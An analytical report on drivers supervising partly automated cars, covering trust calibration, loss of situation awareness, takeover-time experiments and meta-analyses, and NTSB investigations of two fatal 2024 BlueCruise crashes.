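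Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Experience and reputation shape a person's beliefs about the machine, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so a driver who distrusts the car may still look down at an urgent message.

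Trust can go wrong in either direction. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability "calibration", so calibrated trust is trust that fits what the system can do. They add two finer measures:

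- **Resolution** is how far trust changes when capability changes. A driver who trusts the car about as much in heavy rain as on a dry day has poor resolution if the rain degrades its cameras.
- **Functional specificity** is how far a person trusts each function separately. A driver with low specificity may see the car keep its lane perfectly for a year and come to trust it to brake for stationary vehicles, which is a different function.

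Experience alone is a poor way to calibrate trust in a system that rarely fails. Suppose a driver has travelled 4,000 miles in a car and would recognise any error it made. If the car errs once per 1,000 miles on average, the chance that the driver has seen no errors is e^(−4), or about 2%. If it errs once per 10,000 miles, the chance is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. About two in three drivers of the more reliable car would therefore have seen nothing to distinguish it from a perfect one, so their trust would be too high even though it was a reasonable response to their experience.

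### The driver's picture of the traffic goes stale

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of a driver who sees that another car's front wheel is turned, understands that the car might pull out, and gets ready to brake.

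People build this picture as they drive. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, who keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions about the process rather than the raw readings. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can only act on minimal information. Similarly, a driver who looks up from a screen may see the blocked lane at once but not know that a motorcycle has been coming up on the left for the last ten seconds.

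Drivers can also lose track of what the automation is doing, which de Winter and colleagues call a loss of mode awareness. If lane-keeping has switched off while speed control remains on, a driver who has not noticed will wait for the car to steer around a bend.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. She bases this on a review of several decades of research, which she combines into a model of how people oversee autonomous systems.

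Automated driving can also improve situation awareness, and De Winter and colleagues point to several studies in which it did. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, probably because a driver who does not have to steer has more capacity left for looking around. The outcome therefore depends on what drivers do with that spare capacity.

Level 2 does not meet the standard Bainbridge set for sudden failures. She accepted manual shutdown for processes that operators can leave alone for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. She held that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A driver travelling at 120 km/h has only a few seconds to respond when the vehicle ahead changes lanes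 and reveals a stationary car.

### Skill fades with disuse

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how hard to act and when. Someone who has only monitored for years may therefore be a beginner again. They also take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. In a car, this loss of skill would show up as wrenching the wheel, overcorrecting and swerving.

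She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The first owners of partly automated cars likewise learned to drive without automation.

The evidence that automation causes skill loss is thin. Existing studies are correlational, and De Winter and colleagues found few experiments. They present results from a 1950s laboratory experiment in which people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead, then stopped practising for a year or two. In their first 15 minutes back, participants performed worse than at the end of practice. Other research suggests that people retain such continuous skills fairly well and forget step-by-step procedures more readily. Steering is a continuous skill, and most people with a Level 2 car still steer it themselves on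 ordinary streets. Skill loss is therefore probably a smaller problem for them than inattention, though it could grow as cars take over more of each trip.

### When a better car is more dangerous

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on how they combine with improvements in the car. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied this for test vehicles with a safety driver on board. They treat car and supervisor as one system, whose failures include the errors that the car makes and the supervisor does not successfully deal with. If *e* is the number of errors the car makes per mile and *m* is the share of them that the driver fails to correct, then

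uncaught errors per mile = e · m

The figures below are purely illustrative.

| | Car errs once per | Driver misses | One uncaught error per |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 miles |
| System B | 10,000 miles | 20% | 50,000 miles |
| System C | 1,000,000 miles | 90% | about 1,100,000 miles |

System B's software is ten times better than System A's, but a person supervising it has twice as many uncaught errors per mile. For B to be an improvement, e_B · m_B has to be less than e_A · m_A. Dividing both sides by e_B · m_A gives the condition

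m_B / m_A < e_A / e_B

Better automation helps only if the driver's miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the car's error rate falls. Here the error rate falls by a factor of 10, but the miss rate rises by a factor of 20. B would have as many missed errors as A if its driver missed 10% of errors.

A driver can't miss more than 100% of a car's errors, so improvements in the car eventually outweigh the decline in supervision. Once a car errs less than once per 100,000 miles, it is safer than System A and its driver combined, even if its own driver catches nothing. The danger is greatest between these two levels of reliability, when the car errs too rarely to keep anyone watching but still often enough to hurt people. Koopman and Osyk similarly conclude that a supervisor may find it harder to ensure safety as the automation matures, because human ability does not change in proportion to the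 failure rate. A company that relaxes its supervision of test cars because they have improved may be doing so when the danger is greatest.

Koopman and Osyk require a supervisor to respond in time and also to handle the failure adequately, so *m* has to include lapses of either kind. If a driver responds to 90% of errors in time and handles 90% of those adequately, the driver deals successfully with 81% of errors, and *m* is 19%. The value of *m* also has to reflect the errors that the car actually makes. A driver who misses 2% of hazards in general might miss 30% of the unlit vehicles at night that the car's cameras also fail to detect. If those are most of the car's errors, using the general figure makes the car and driver together look much safer than they are.

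The formula also leaves out harm that the driver adds, for instance by braking hard for no reason, and it counts a scraped kerb the same as a fatal crash. Both problems are easy to fix. Finding out how quickly real drivers' miss rates rise as cars improve is harder, because the theory predicts only that they rise and not by how much.

### Reminders, shared control and training

Designers can try to keep the miss rate down by countering fading attention. Many cars, for example, remind drivers to look at the road or hold the wheel. Bainbridge discussed an older version of this idea, in which operators had to keep a written log of their instrument readings, and observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

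Victor and colleagues report a similar result from a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object in their path. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood they needed to act. This is evidence against explanations based only on where people look, and it fits the theory of trust better. Reminders probably still help a driver who would otherwise be reading, but they would not help one who sees the obstacle and waits for the car to avoid it.

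Another approach is shared control, in which the driver and the car control the steering at the same time. Automated driving usually relies on traded control, in which one drives while the other waits. In the version of shared control that de Winter and colleagues discuss, motors apply guiding forces to the steering wheel while the driver keeps steering, so the driver can feel which way the car is steering and push against it. If the car is about to pass a cyclist too closely, the driver is already steering and can correct its path.

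Three researchers had debated shared and traded control for ten years without fully agreeing. One argues that shared control could remedy the known problems of automation, because a driver who is always steering stays aware and can catch errors. Another thinks traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. De Winter and a colleague had earlier found that shared control performs only slightly better than manual driving, though its defenders say its purpose is to keep people involved. The researchers' compromise is that shared control does better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones, but few experiments have compared the two side by side. Shared control also gives up some of the relief from driving that people buy automation for.

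*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored the idea that the computer should take over only part of a task so that the operator stays involved. Some operators seem to want to stay involved anyway. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no managers were present.

Training is the remaining option. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, simulator sessions. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For drivers, this could mean regular manual driving and practice with situations their car is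 known to handle badly.

Training is a less promising remedy for inattention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. A driver can learn that the car may miss stationary vehicles, pass a test on it, and still stop looking for them after six months without encountering one.

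### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, and several may apply to the same driver on the same trip. But they make different predictions, which experiments and observation can test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | Drivers miss more errors late in a long drive, even with nothing else to do | Drivers who only watch the road do as well after an hour as after five minutes |
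| Complacency | Drivers with another task check less once the car has behaved consistently | Having another task makes no difference, or drivers check just as little when the car's reliability keeps changing |
| Poorly calibrated trust | Drivers watch less after weeks without incident, and respond better to a limitation they have experienced | Drivers whose trust matches the car's abilities intervene no better than those who trust it too much |
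| Loss of situation awareness | Drivers who respond promptly still choose badly at first, and do better with a longer time budget | Drivers who were looking away choose as well as those who were watching |
| Skill loss | Heavy users of automation drive worse by hand than similar light users, even when alert | No difference appears after years of use |

A simulator study that lasts an afternoon can test the predictions about vigilance, complacency and situation awareness. Slow changes in trust and skill only show up in people who have used a partly autonomous car for months or years. Those people usually chose to buy the car, so if they are less attentive or less skilled than other drivers, researchers still have to show that they were not like that before.

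## Experiments on how drivers take back control

Most research on takeovers uses driving simulators, where experimenters can expose dozens of people to the same hazard without hurting anyone. The usual experiment tests conditional automation. The car drives while the volunteer does something else, then an alert sounds, and the experimenters record how soon the volunteer acts and what happens next. Fewer experiments cover silent failures, in which the automation fails without an alert.

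### A trial in the Delft simulator

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, describe a fairly typical experiment at Delft University of Technology. Fifty-seven drivers aged 18 to 72 sat in a simulator with three large screens and no moving platform. They learned what the automation could and could not do, practised for ten minutes, and then went through nine takeovers. Each one ran as follows:

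1. The car drives itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. The driver follows a blue box that changes position, and presses a button when the box is where it was *n* steps earlier. This is an "n-back" task, which loads working memory more heavily as *n* rises from 0 to 2.
2. After 30 to 60 seconds, at a moment the driver cannot predict, the car comes within seven seconds of a crash site. It beeps three times and shows "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen.
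3. The driver drops the memory task and resumes driving.
4. The driver moves into the left lane, passes the crash and returns to the right lane.
5. Once it seems safe, the driver hands control back to the car. During a break, the driver rates their satisfaction with the takeover and their fear of an accident, and says how much more or less time they would have liked.

The nine takeovers combined three levels of the memory task with three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre). The order differed between drivers so that practice would not favour one combination.

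Every driver got past the crash every time. Traffic density affected how well they did so more than the memory task did. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, worried more and were less satisfied. Their minimum time to collision, the fewest seconds they had left before an impact if nothing changed, was also shorter. Harder memory tasks also shortened the minimum time to collision and increased worry, but had no significant effect on how hard drivers braked or how sharply they steered.

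### How much time is enough

The Delft researchers were mainly interested in the buffer, the time left after the driver's first control action. A driver who gets seven seconds' warning and acts after two has a buffer of five seconds. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds were the most satisfied and the least worried, and they braked and steered more gently than drivers with short buffers. Results were hardly better at six seconds than at five.

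This result is weaker evidence for giving drivers more time than it appears. Every takeover request came seven seconds ahead, so buffers differed only because takeover times did. The finding that a buffer of five to six seconds works best therefore means only that drivers who took over within one to two seconds did best. Those drivers may have been more skilled or driving in lighter traffic. Researchers would have to vary the warning time to find out whether slower drivers would do as well with a longer warning.

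The drivers themselves wanted more than seven seconds, and slower drivers wanted more than quick ones. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to their answers:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

By this formula, a driver who takes two seconds to act would like a time budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five seconds about 10.4. Since nobody crashed, the researchers interpret these answers as a wish for less stress rather than a sign that seven seconds was unsafe.

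They then set values for an adaptive time budget, in which the car adds a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time: 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Its average error against the drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. That is a modest gain, given that the two buffer values came from the same drivers' preferences. The buffer also drops awkwardly just above three seconds, so a driver predicted to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slower one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. Smoothing the drop would be easy, but nobody has yet driven with either version of the rule.

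Too much time may also be a problem. In their review of takeover research, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U in which takeovers improve as the time budget rises above the time the driver needs, then get worse once the budget is unnecessarily long. The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the decline. Drivers with very little time tend to overreact, and drivers with more time control the car more steadily and crash less. Beyond some point extra time stops helping. The curve is qualitative, so designers can't use it to determine when a time budget becomes too long.

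Experiments differ on the best buffer. The Delft paper cites one in which drivers preferred seven seconds between a first and a second warning, but paid more attention to their other task when the interval was nine. In another, drivers tried buffers of three to six seconds and liked four best, which is shorter than the Delft result. The best buffer probably depends on the manoeuvre, and all nine Delft takeovers required the same lane change.

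### What makes a takeover faster or slower

The largest collection of results is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 129 experiments, almost all published between 2015 and 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down for a minute.

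Some later work, including the review by Liang and colleagues, describes these figures as 520 takeovers. But each figure is an average over a group of drivers, so individual takeover times vary more than the figures do.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways because each has a different weakness. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. This supports claims about cause, but each comparison used only four to 17 experiments. They then looked for correlations across all the experiments, which uses far more data but can be misleading. For example, drivers seemed to respond faster when they faced a more complex decision, probably because experimenters had also made those situations more urgent. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of many factors at once and allows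 for unexplained differences between experiments.

The model's baseline is a Level 3 car that sounds an alert less than about eight seconds before a collision. The driver is looking at something other than the road but has nothing in their hands, and no other road users affect what they should do. The predicted mean takeover time is 2.15 seconds. Changing one thing at a time gives these estimates:

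| Change from the baseline | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The driver must allow for other road users | 2.58 s |
| The alert makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The alert also vibrates | 1.80 s |
| 8 to 15 seconds are available | 2.75 s |
| 15 seconds or more are available | 3.43 s |
| The car is at Level 2 | 1.62 s |

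The model uses logarithms, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the mean by e^0.231, or 1.26, and having to allow for other road users by e^0.182, or 1.20. A driver in both situations would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds.

Drivers take longer to take back control when they have more time to do so. In comparisons within experiments, a larger time budget added 1.35 seconds to the mean takeover time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they want to. With time to spare, a driver may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care.

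Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, in which mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers were warned 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds ahead, respectively. On these averages, a driver given seven seconds instead of three takes 1.9 seconds longer to act but has 2.1 seconds more for the manoeuvre. The averages come from different experiments, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that earlier warnings leave drivers more time to manoeuvre even though they respond more slowly.

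In comparisons within experiments, drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take back control, while those looking at a screen without holding anything took only 0.29 seconds longer. Much of the delay seems to come from moving the arms back to the controls, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest barring handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and mounting the screen in the car instead. Listening tasks and tasks that only load memory had no clear effect on how soon drivers acted.

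Heavy traffic can delay a takeover more than a phone conversation does. In an experiment whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Both this experiment and the meta-analysis found little difference between young and old drivers, although some of the meta-analysis's comparisons were between people of about 20 and people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and act sooner than they need to.

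Drivers responded about one second faster in their second takeover than in their first. They were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for instance because requests came at regular intervals. Both differences are large relative to the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

Drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner with either a sound or a vibration than with a purely visual alert, although no more than five experiments tested each comparison. A driver who is reading can easily miss an icon. Refining a sound or vibration alert further brings little benefit. For example, alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, though they may still help drivers choose what to do.

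### After the first touch

A driver's first input may be a bad one, such as a violent swerve, and a quick response is sometimes a sign of panic. Zhang and colleagues did not analyse takeover quality, and they warn that several experiments found fast but hazardous reactions under short time budgets.

The Delft researchers divided the time after the first input into two parts. The "safety buffer" lasts until the driver has finished braking or changing lanes, and the "comfort buffer" is the rest of the seven seconds. Drivers who finished the evasive manoeuvre in under a second tended to have rushed it, so Liang and colleagues recommend allowing at least one second for it. A longer comfort buffer was associated with gentler braking but made no significant difference to the other five measures, including how worried or satisfied drivers were.

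Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, timed this later phase in a simulator at Villanova University in the United States. Timing began when a driver first touched the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and ended when the driver had halted before the hazard, changed lanes or gone past. The 38 drivers faced two hazards: a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and a crashed or stationary vehicle in the left lane. The drivers faced each hazard with no other task, during a conversation, and during a spoken 2-back memory task.

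With no other task, drivers took about 15 seconds after the first input to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the vehicle. They also braked harder and varied their speed more for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly. A driver can pick a way round a stationary vehicle and stick to it, but has to keep watching what a pedestrian does.

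Both durations are several times the usual takeover time, so a driver who has "taken over" after two or three seconds still has most of the work to do. But part of each duration is the time it takes to reach the hazard, and even a good driver needs time to slow down for a pedestrian, so the results do not show that drivers struggled to control the car for 15 seconds. Neither this experiment nor the one in Delft measured how long drivers took to steer as steadily as normal.

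Azimi and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the two hazards also weakens the comparison between them. The pedestrian consistently came earlier in the session, so drivers had more practice by the time they met the vehicle. Practice may explain some of the gap of more than six seconds, but in the meta-analysis it sped up a driver's first input by only about a second. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is often enough to distinguish 15 seconds from 8.6 but not to describe individual jabs at the brake.

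Unexpectedly, drivers who had nothing to do but watch rated the takeovers as more mentally demanding than drivers doing the memory task did (3.9 against 2.7 for the pedestrian), and their skin showed more of the small electrical responses that accompany arousal. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring is itself a strain, and that a light task might keep drivers in a steadier state. They also raise the possibility that drivers who expected a takeover neglected the memory task and watched the road. Only the first explanation would support giving drivers something to do, and the light task did not make the takeovers any quicker.

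### Distances and the slowest drivers

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, or about 83 metres in three seconds and 194 metres in seven. If an obstacle is seven seconds ahead and the car holds its speed until the driver acts, the distance left and the braking needed to stop within it are as follows:

| Driver brakes after | Distance covered | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
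|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 28 m | 167 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 83 m | 111 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 5 s | 139 m | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 167 m | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

The last column is v²/2d, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* the distance left. Goodall's figure of about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h implies a maximum deceleration of about 9.3 m/s². A driver who brakes after three seconds can stop without braking hard, one who brakes after five has to brake hard, and one who brakes after six will hit the obstacle unless there is room to steer round it. To stop in time, the driver must start full braking within about 5.5 seconds of the request, so not all of the seven-second time budget is available for reacting.

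An average takeover time of about three seconds seems to fit comfortably inside that limit, but the drivers who crash are the slow ones. Published takeover times are skewed to the right: most are fairly short, and a few are very long. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve, has this shape. As an illustration, suppose that takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. The logarithm then has variance σ² and mean μ:

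σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

The share of takeovers that last longer than seven seconds is

P(T > 7) = 1 − Φ((ln 7 − 0.987) / 0.472) ≈ 0.021

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. About 2% of drivers, or one in 50, would not have touched the controls when the car reached the obstacle. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the figure at 0.4%, so a designer who assumed one would underestimate the problem by a factor of five. About 6% would act later than the 5.5 seconds at which full braking can still stop the car. A ten-second budget would cut the share of drivers who had not acted in time from 2% to 0.3%.

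A small increase in the mean takeover time can greatly increase the number of these late drivers. If everybody in the example held a phone, and that multiplied every takeover time by 1.26 as in the meta-analysis, the mean would rise from 3 to 3.8 seconds and the share of drivers needing more than seven seconds would triple, from 2% to about 6%. This calculation assumes that the spread grows with the mean. The data support that assumption, since Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between mean takeover times and their standard deviations.

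These percentages are not estimates for real cars, because a Level 3 car would normally slow down while it waited and might stop itself if nobody responded. But the true proportion of very late drivers may be higher than a curve fitted to published results suggests. Some drivers in experiments never responded, and researchers usually left them out of the average because they had no takeover time to report. Azimi and colleagues also excluded trials in which they could not identify a first input. A driver who has fallen asleep does not behave like any driver in the main part of the distribution. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say that their meta-analysis cannot establish what time budget would be safe.

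### Carrying the results over to the road

People in a takeover experiment know that they will have to take over. The Delft drivers got nine requests in one session and waited at most a minute for each. An owner of a Level 3 car might wait months. Given the effects of practice and expectation in the meta-analysis, an owner could easily take a second or more longer than the published averages to respond to a first surprise request. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of those averages include practised takeovers.

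Volunteers also follow instructions. The Delft researchers told theirs to abandon the memory task as soon as they heard the alert, and the volunteers had no personal reason to continue it. A driver halfway through an angry email may want to finish the sentence before taking over.

Drivers in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt and may feel less need to hurry, but the overall effect of this on the results is unclear. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But if those drivers were mostly trained testers who were watching the road, that explains more of the difference than the use of simulators does. Zhang and colleagues think that simulator results are more reliable about the direction of an effect than about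 its size in seconds. The finding that phones slow people down should therefore hold on the road, but the 2.72-second figure may not.

The trials are also too short to show attention fading. In Delft, the periods of automated driving before takeover requests totalled at most nine minutes over the whole session, well short of the half-hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail. Short trials are better suited to questions about the few seconds after an alert, such as whether a driver should be holding a phone.

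### When no alert comes

Of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis, only 34 came from conditions without a takeover request. In comparisons within the same experiment, a request shortened takeover times by 0.58 seconds. That figure probably understates the benefit of a request, since a driver who never noticed the problem would have had no takeover time to include.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures in a simulator in Guangzhou, China, with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who already knew driver assistance systems. The partly automated car drove a loop through a town, and each driver met six hazards that it failed to deal with. Three were in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. In every case the hazard, or a clue to it, was visible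 for 8 to 15 seconds.

Drivers failed to intervene in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15%. When they did intervene, they were often late, with an average lead time of 1.1 seconds. Lead time was 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds shorter for hidden hazards than for visible ones. Drivers were also less likely to intervene at night or when the hazard was hidden.

The real failure rate would probably have been higher than 15%. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful once the driver had turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10%. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment did not show whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, for example, it would need about 10 metres to stop under full braking, and at that speed it would cover 10 metres in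 0.75 seconds. A driver who pressed the brake half a second before the collision would still have hit the pedestrian, but the takeover would have been counted as successful.

These drivers also had reason to expect failures, since they had practised one silent failure beforehand and then met another roughly every five minutes. Their miss rate was still 15%, so it is probably higher among drivers who have not seen a failure in months, at least for hazards as difficult as these.

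The experiment tested augmented-reality displays, which project graphics onto the driver's view of the road, that might reveal a silent failure. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. A second group saw a green line marking the car's planned path, which could run straight through the hazard in a failure. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

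When the researchers compared the groups directly, the displays did not significantly change how often drivers intervened. With only six drivers for each combination of display and lighting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a further analysis, the researchers found an indirect effect: drivers with displays reported better situation awareness, and drivers who reported better awareness intervened more often. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, when they knew how it had turned out. Someone who has just failed to react to a pedestrian is likely to report poor awareness, so the causal link could run the other way. Wang and colleagues also write in their discussion that drivers felt more aware at night, but their statistical results show the opposite.

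Boxes alone improved reported awareness the most but did not significantly increase trust. Adding the green line to the boxes reduced reported awareness compared with boxes alone, perhaps because the view became cluttered. Compared with no display, the line alone raised trust by about 16 points, and the line and boxes together raised it by about 21, on a scale where the average across all drivers was 46. These increases are worrying because the car kept failing during the experiment. Showing drivers the car's planned actions may make them more comfortable with it even when those actions are wrong.

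A driver can see a hazard and still not act, as in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues. Such a driver needs to understand that the car will not avoid the hazard. Of the displays tested in Guangzhou, the green line comes closest to making this clear, because it can show the car's path running into the obstacle. The driver still has to compare the line with the road, and may be less inclined to check if the line increases their trust in the car.

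## What crash investigations found about human fallback

Crash investigations involve drivers who did not know anyone would study them, often in cars they had used for months. Investigators reconstruct the crash from the wreck and whatever the car recorded in the last few seconds before impact. The fullest recent accounts concern two fatal crashes in 2024, both involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es driving hands-free under BlueCruise.

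### San Antonio: three short glances at the road

The driver in San Antonio was a 44-year-old man who had bought his Ford new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. At 9:48 p.m. he was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the legal limit in Texas, but NTSB investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

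Another driver had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, but estimated doing so at least five seconds earlier, so the Honda did not suddenly appear from behind that driver's car. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Ford's driver had a clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

The car's driver monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five:

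| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total. The report elsewhere gives the total as 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single glance. At the deceleration of 9.3 m/s² used earlier for full braking, a car travelling at 74.7 mph needs about 60 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.8 seconds at that speed. Only the first of his three glances came early enough for braking to prevent the crash. In the 0.4 seconds that glance lasted, he would have had to recognise that the shape ahead was a car and that it was not moving.

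People are better at spotting hazards in a brief glimpse of the road when they expect them. In laboratory work that NTSB investigators cite, some people detected obvious hazards in road footage lasting under half a second when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1% of scenes did, people missed 57% of the hazards. Driving on an empty motorway at night is much closer to the second condition. The driver in the crash told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

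The car had alerted him to look up 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant that he had been looking away continuously for five or eight seconds. The NTSB adds these periods to the four seconds he looked away just before the crash and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The sum is slightly too high, because most of the first period fell before the last 30 seconds. The recordings show that he looked away for at least 10 to 13 of those 30 seconds, and he may have looked away at other times without triggering an alert.

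The second alert in San Antonio came a second earlier than the takeover requests in the Delft experiment, where nobody crashed. But a takeover request means that the driver needs to take control, whereas this alert meant only that he had been looking away, and it required only that he look up. It did not warn him about the Honda, which the car had not identified as a hazard.

### Philadelphia: an impaired driver at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone

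Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a second Mach-E was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had parked behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at about 72 mph. The crash killed both of the other drivers, one standing in the road and the other getting out of his car.

The Ford's driver was 23 and had been drinking. NTSB investigators used a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL when she crashed, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, though nobody could tell how recently she had used the drug. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph.

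Her speed left her much less time to brake. The curve of the road gave a clear view of the Elantra from about 160 metres. A driver who saw it at once would have had about 3.3 seconds to begin full braking and still stop at 71 mph, compared with about 6.9 seconds at the posted 45 mph. In practice she had less, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her had probably blocked her view until it swerved round the stopped cars at the last moment. The Ford kept only two seconds of data about the traffic ahead, too little to show when the Genesis moved over.

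In both crashes, another driver had reached the obstacle moments earlier and avoided it, which supports the investigators' view that an attentive driver had a chance of doing so. In Philadelphia, however, the Genesis driver swerved in time but then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

### Why neither car braked

Ford's design choices largely explain why neither car braked for the stopped vehicles. Above 65 mph, the company's adaptive cruise control does not slow the car for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford told NTSB investigators that at long range the sensors may mistake a sign, a bridge or an overpass for a stopped car, and that braking hard for no reason would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual says that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention this limit.

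Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and it was switched on in both cars. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard ahead with a confidence of 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators could not tell whether the driver received it. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to respond to a stationary vehicle at night at such speeds.

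The driver was therefore the only safeguard against a stopped car in conditions where BlueCruise was available and working as designed. The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor in San Antonio because the driver had driven so many miles in the car and could discuss the system with Ford. But he could know how to operate BlueCruise without knowing that it does not respond to stopped cars above 65 mph, which he would not have learned from the manual or from thousands of uneventful miles.

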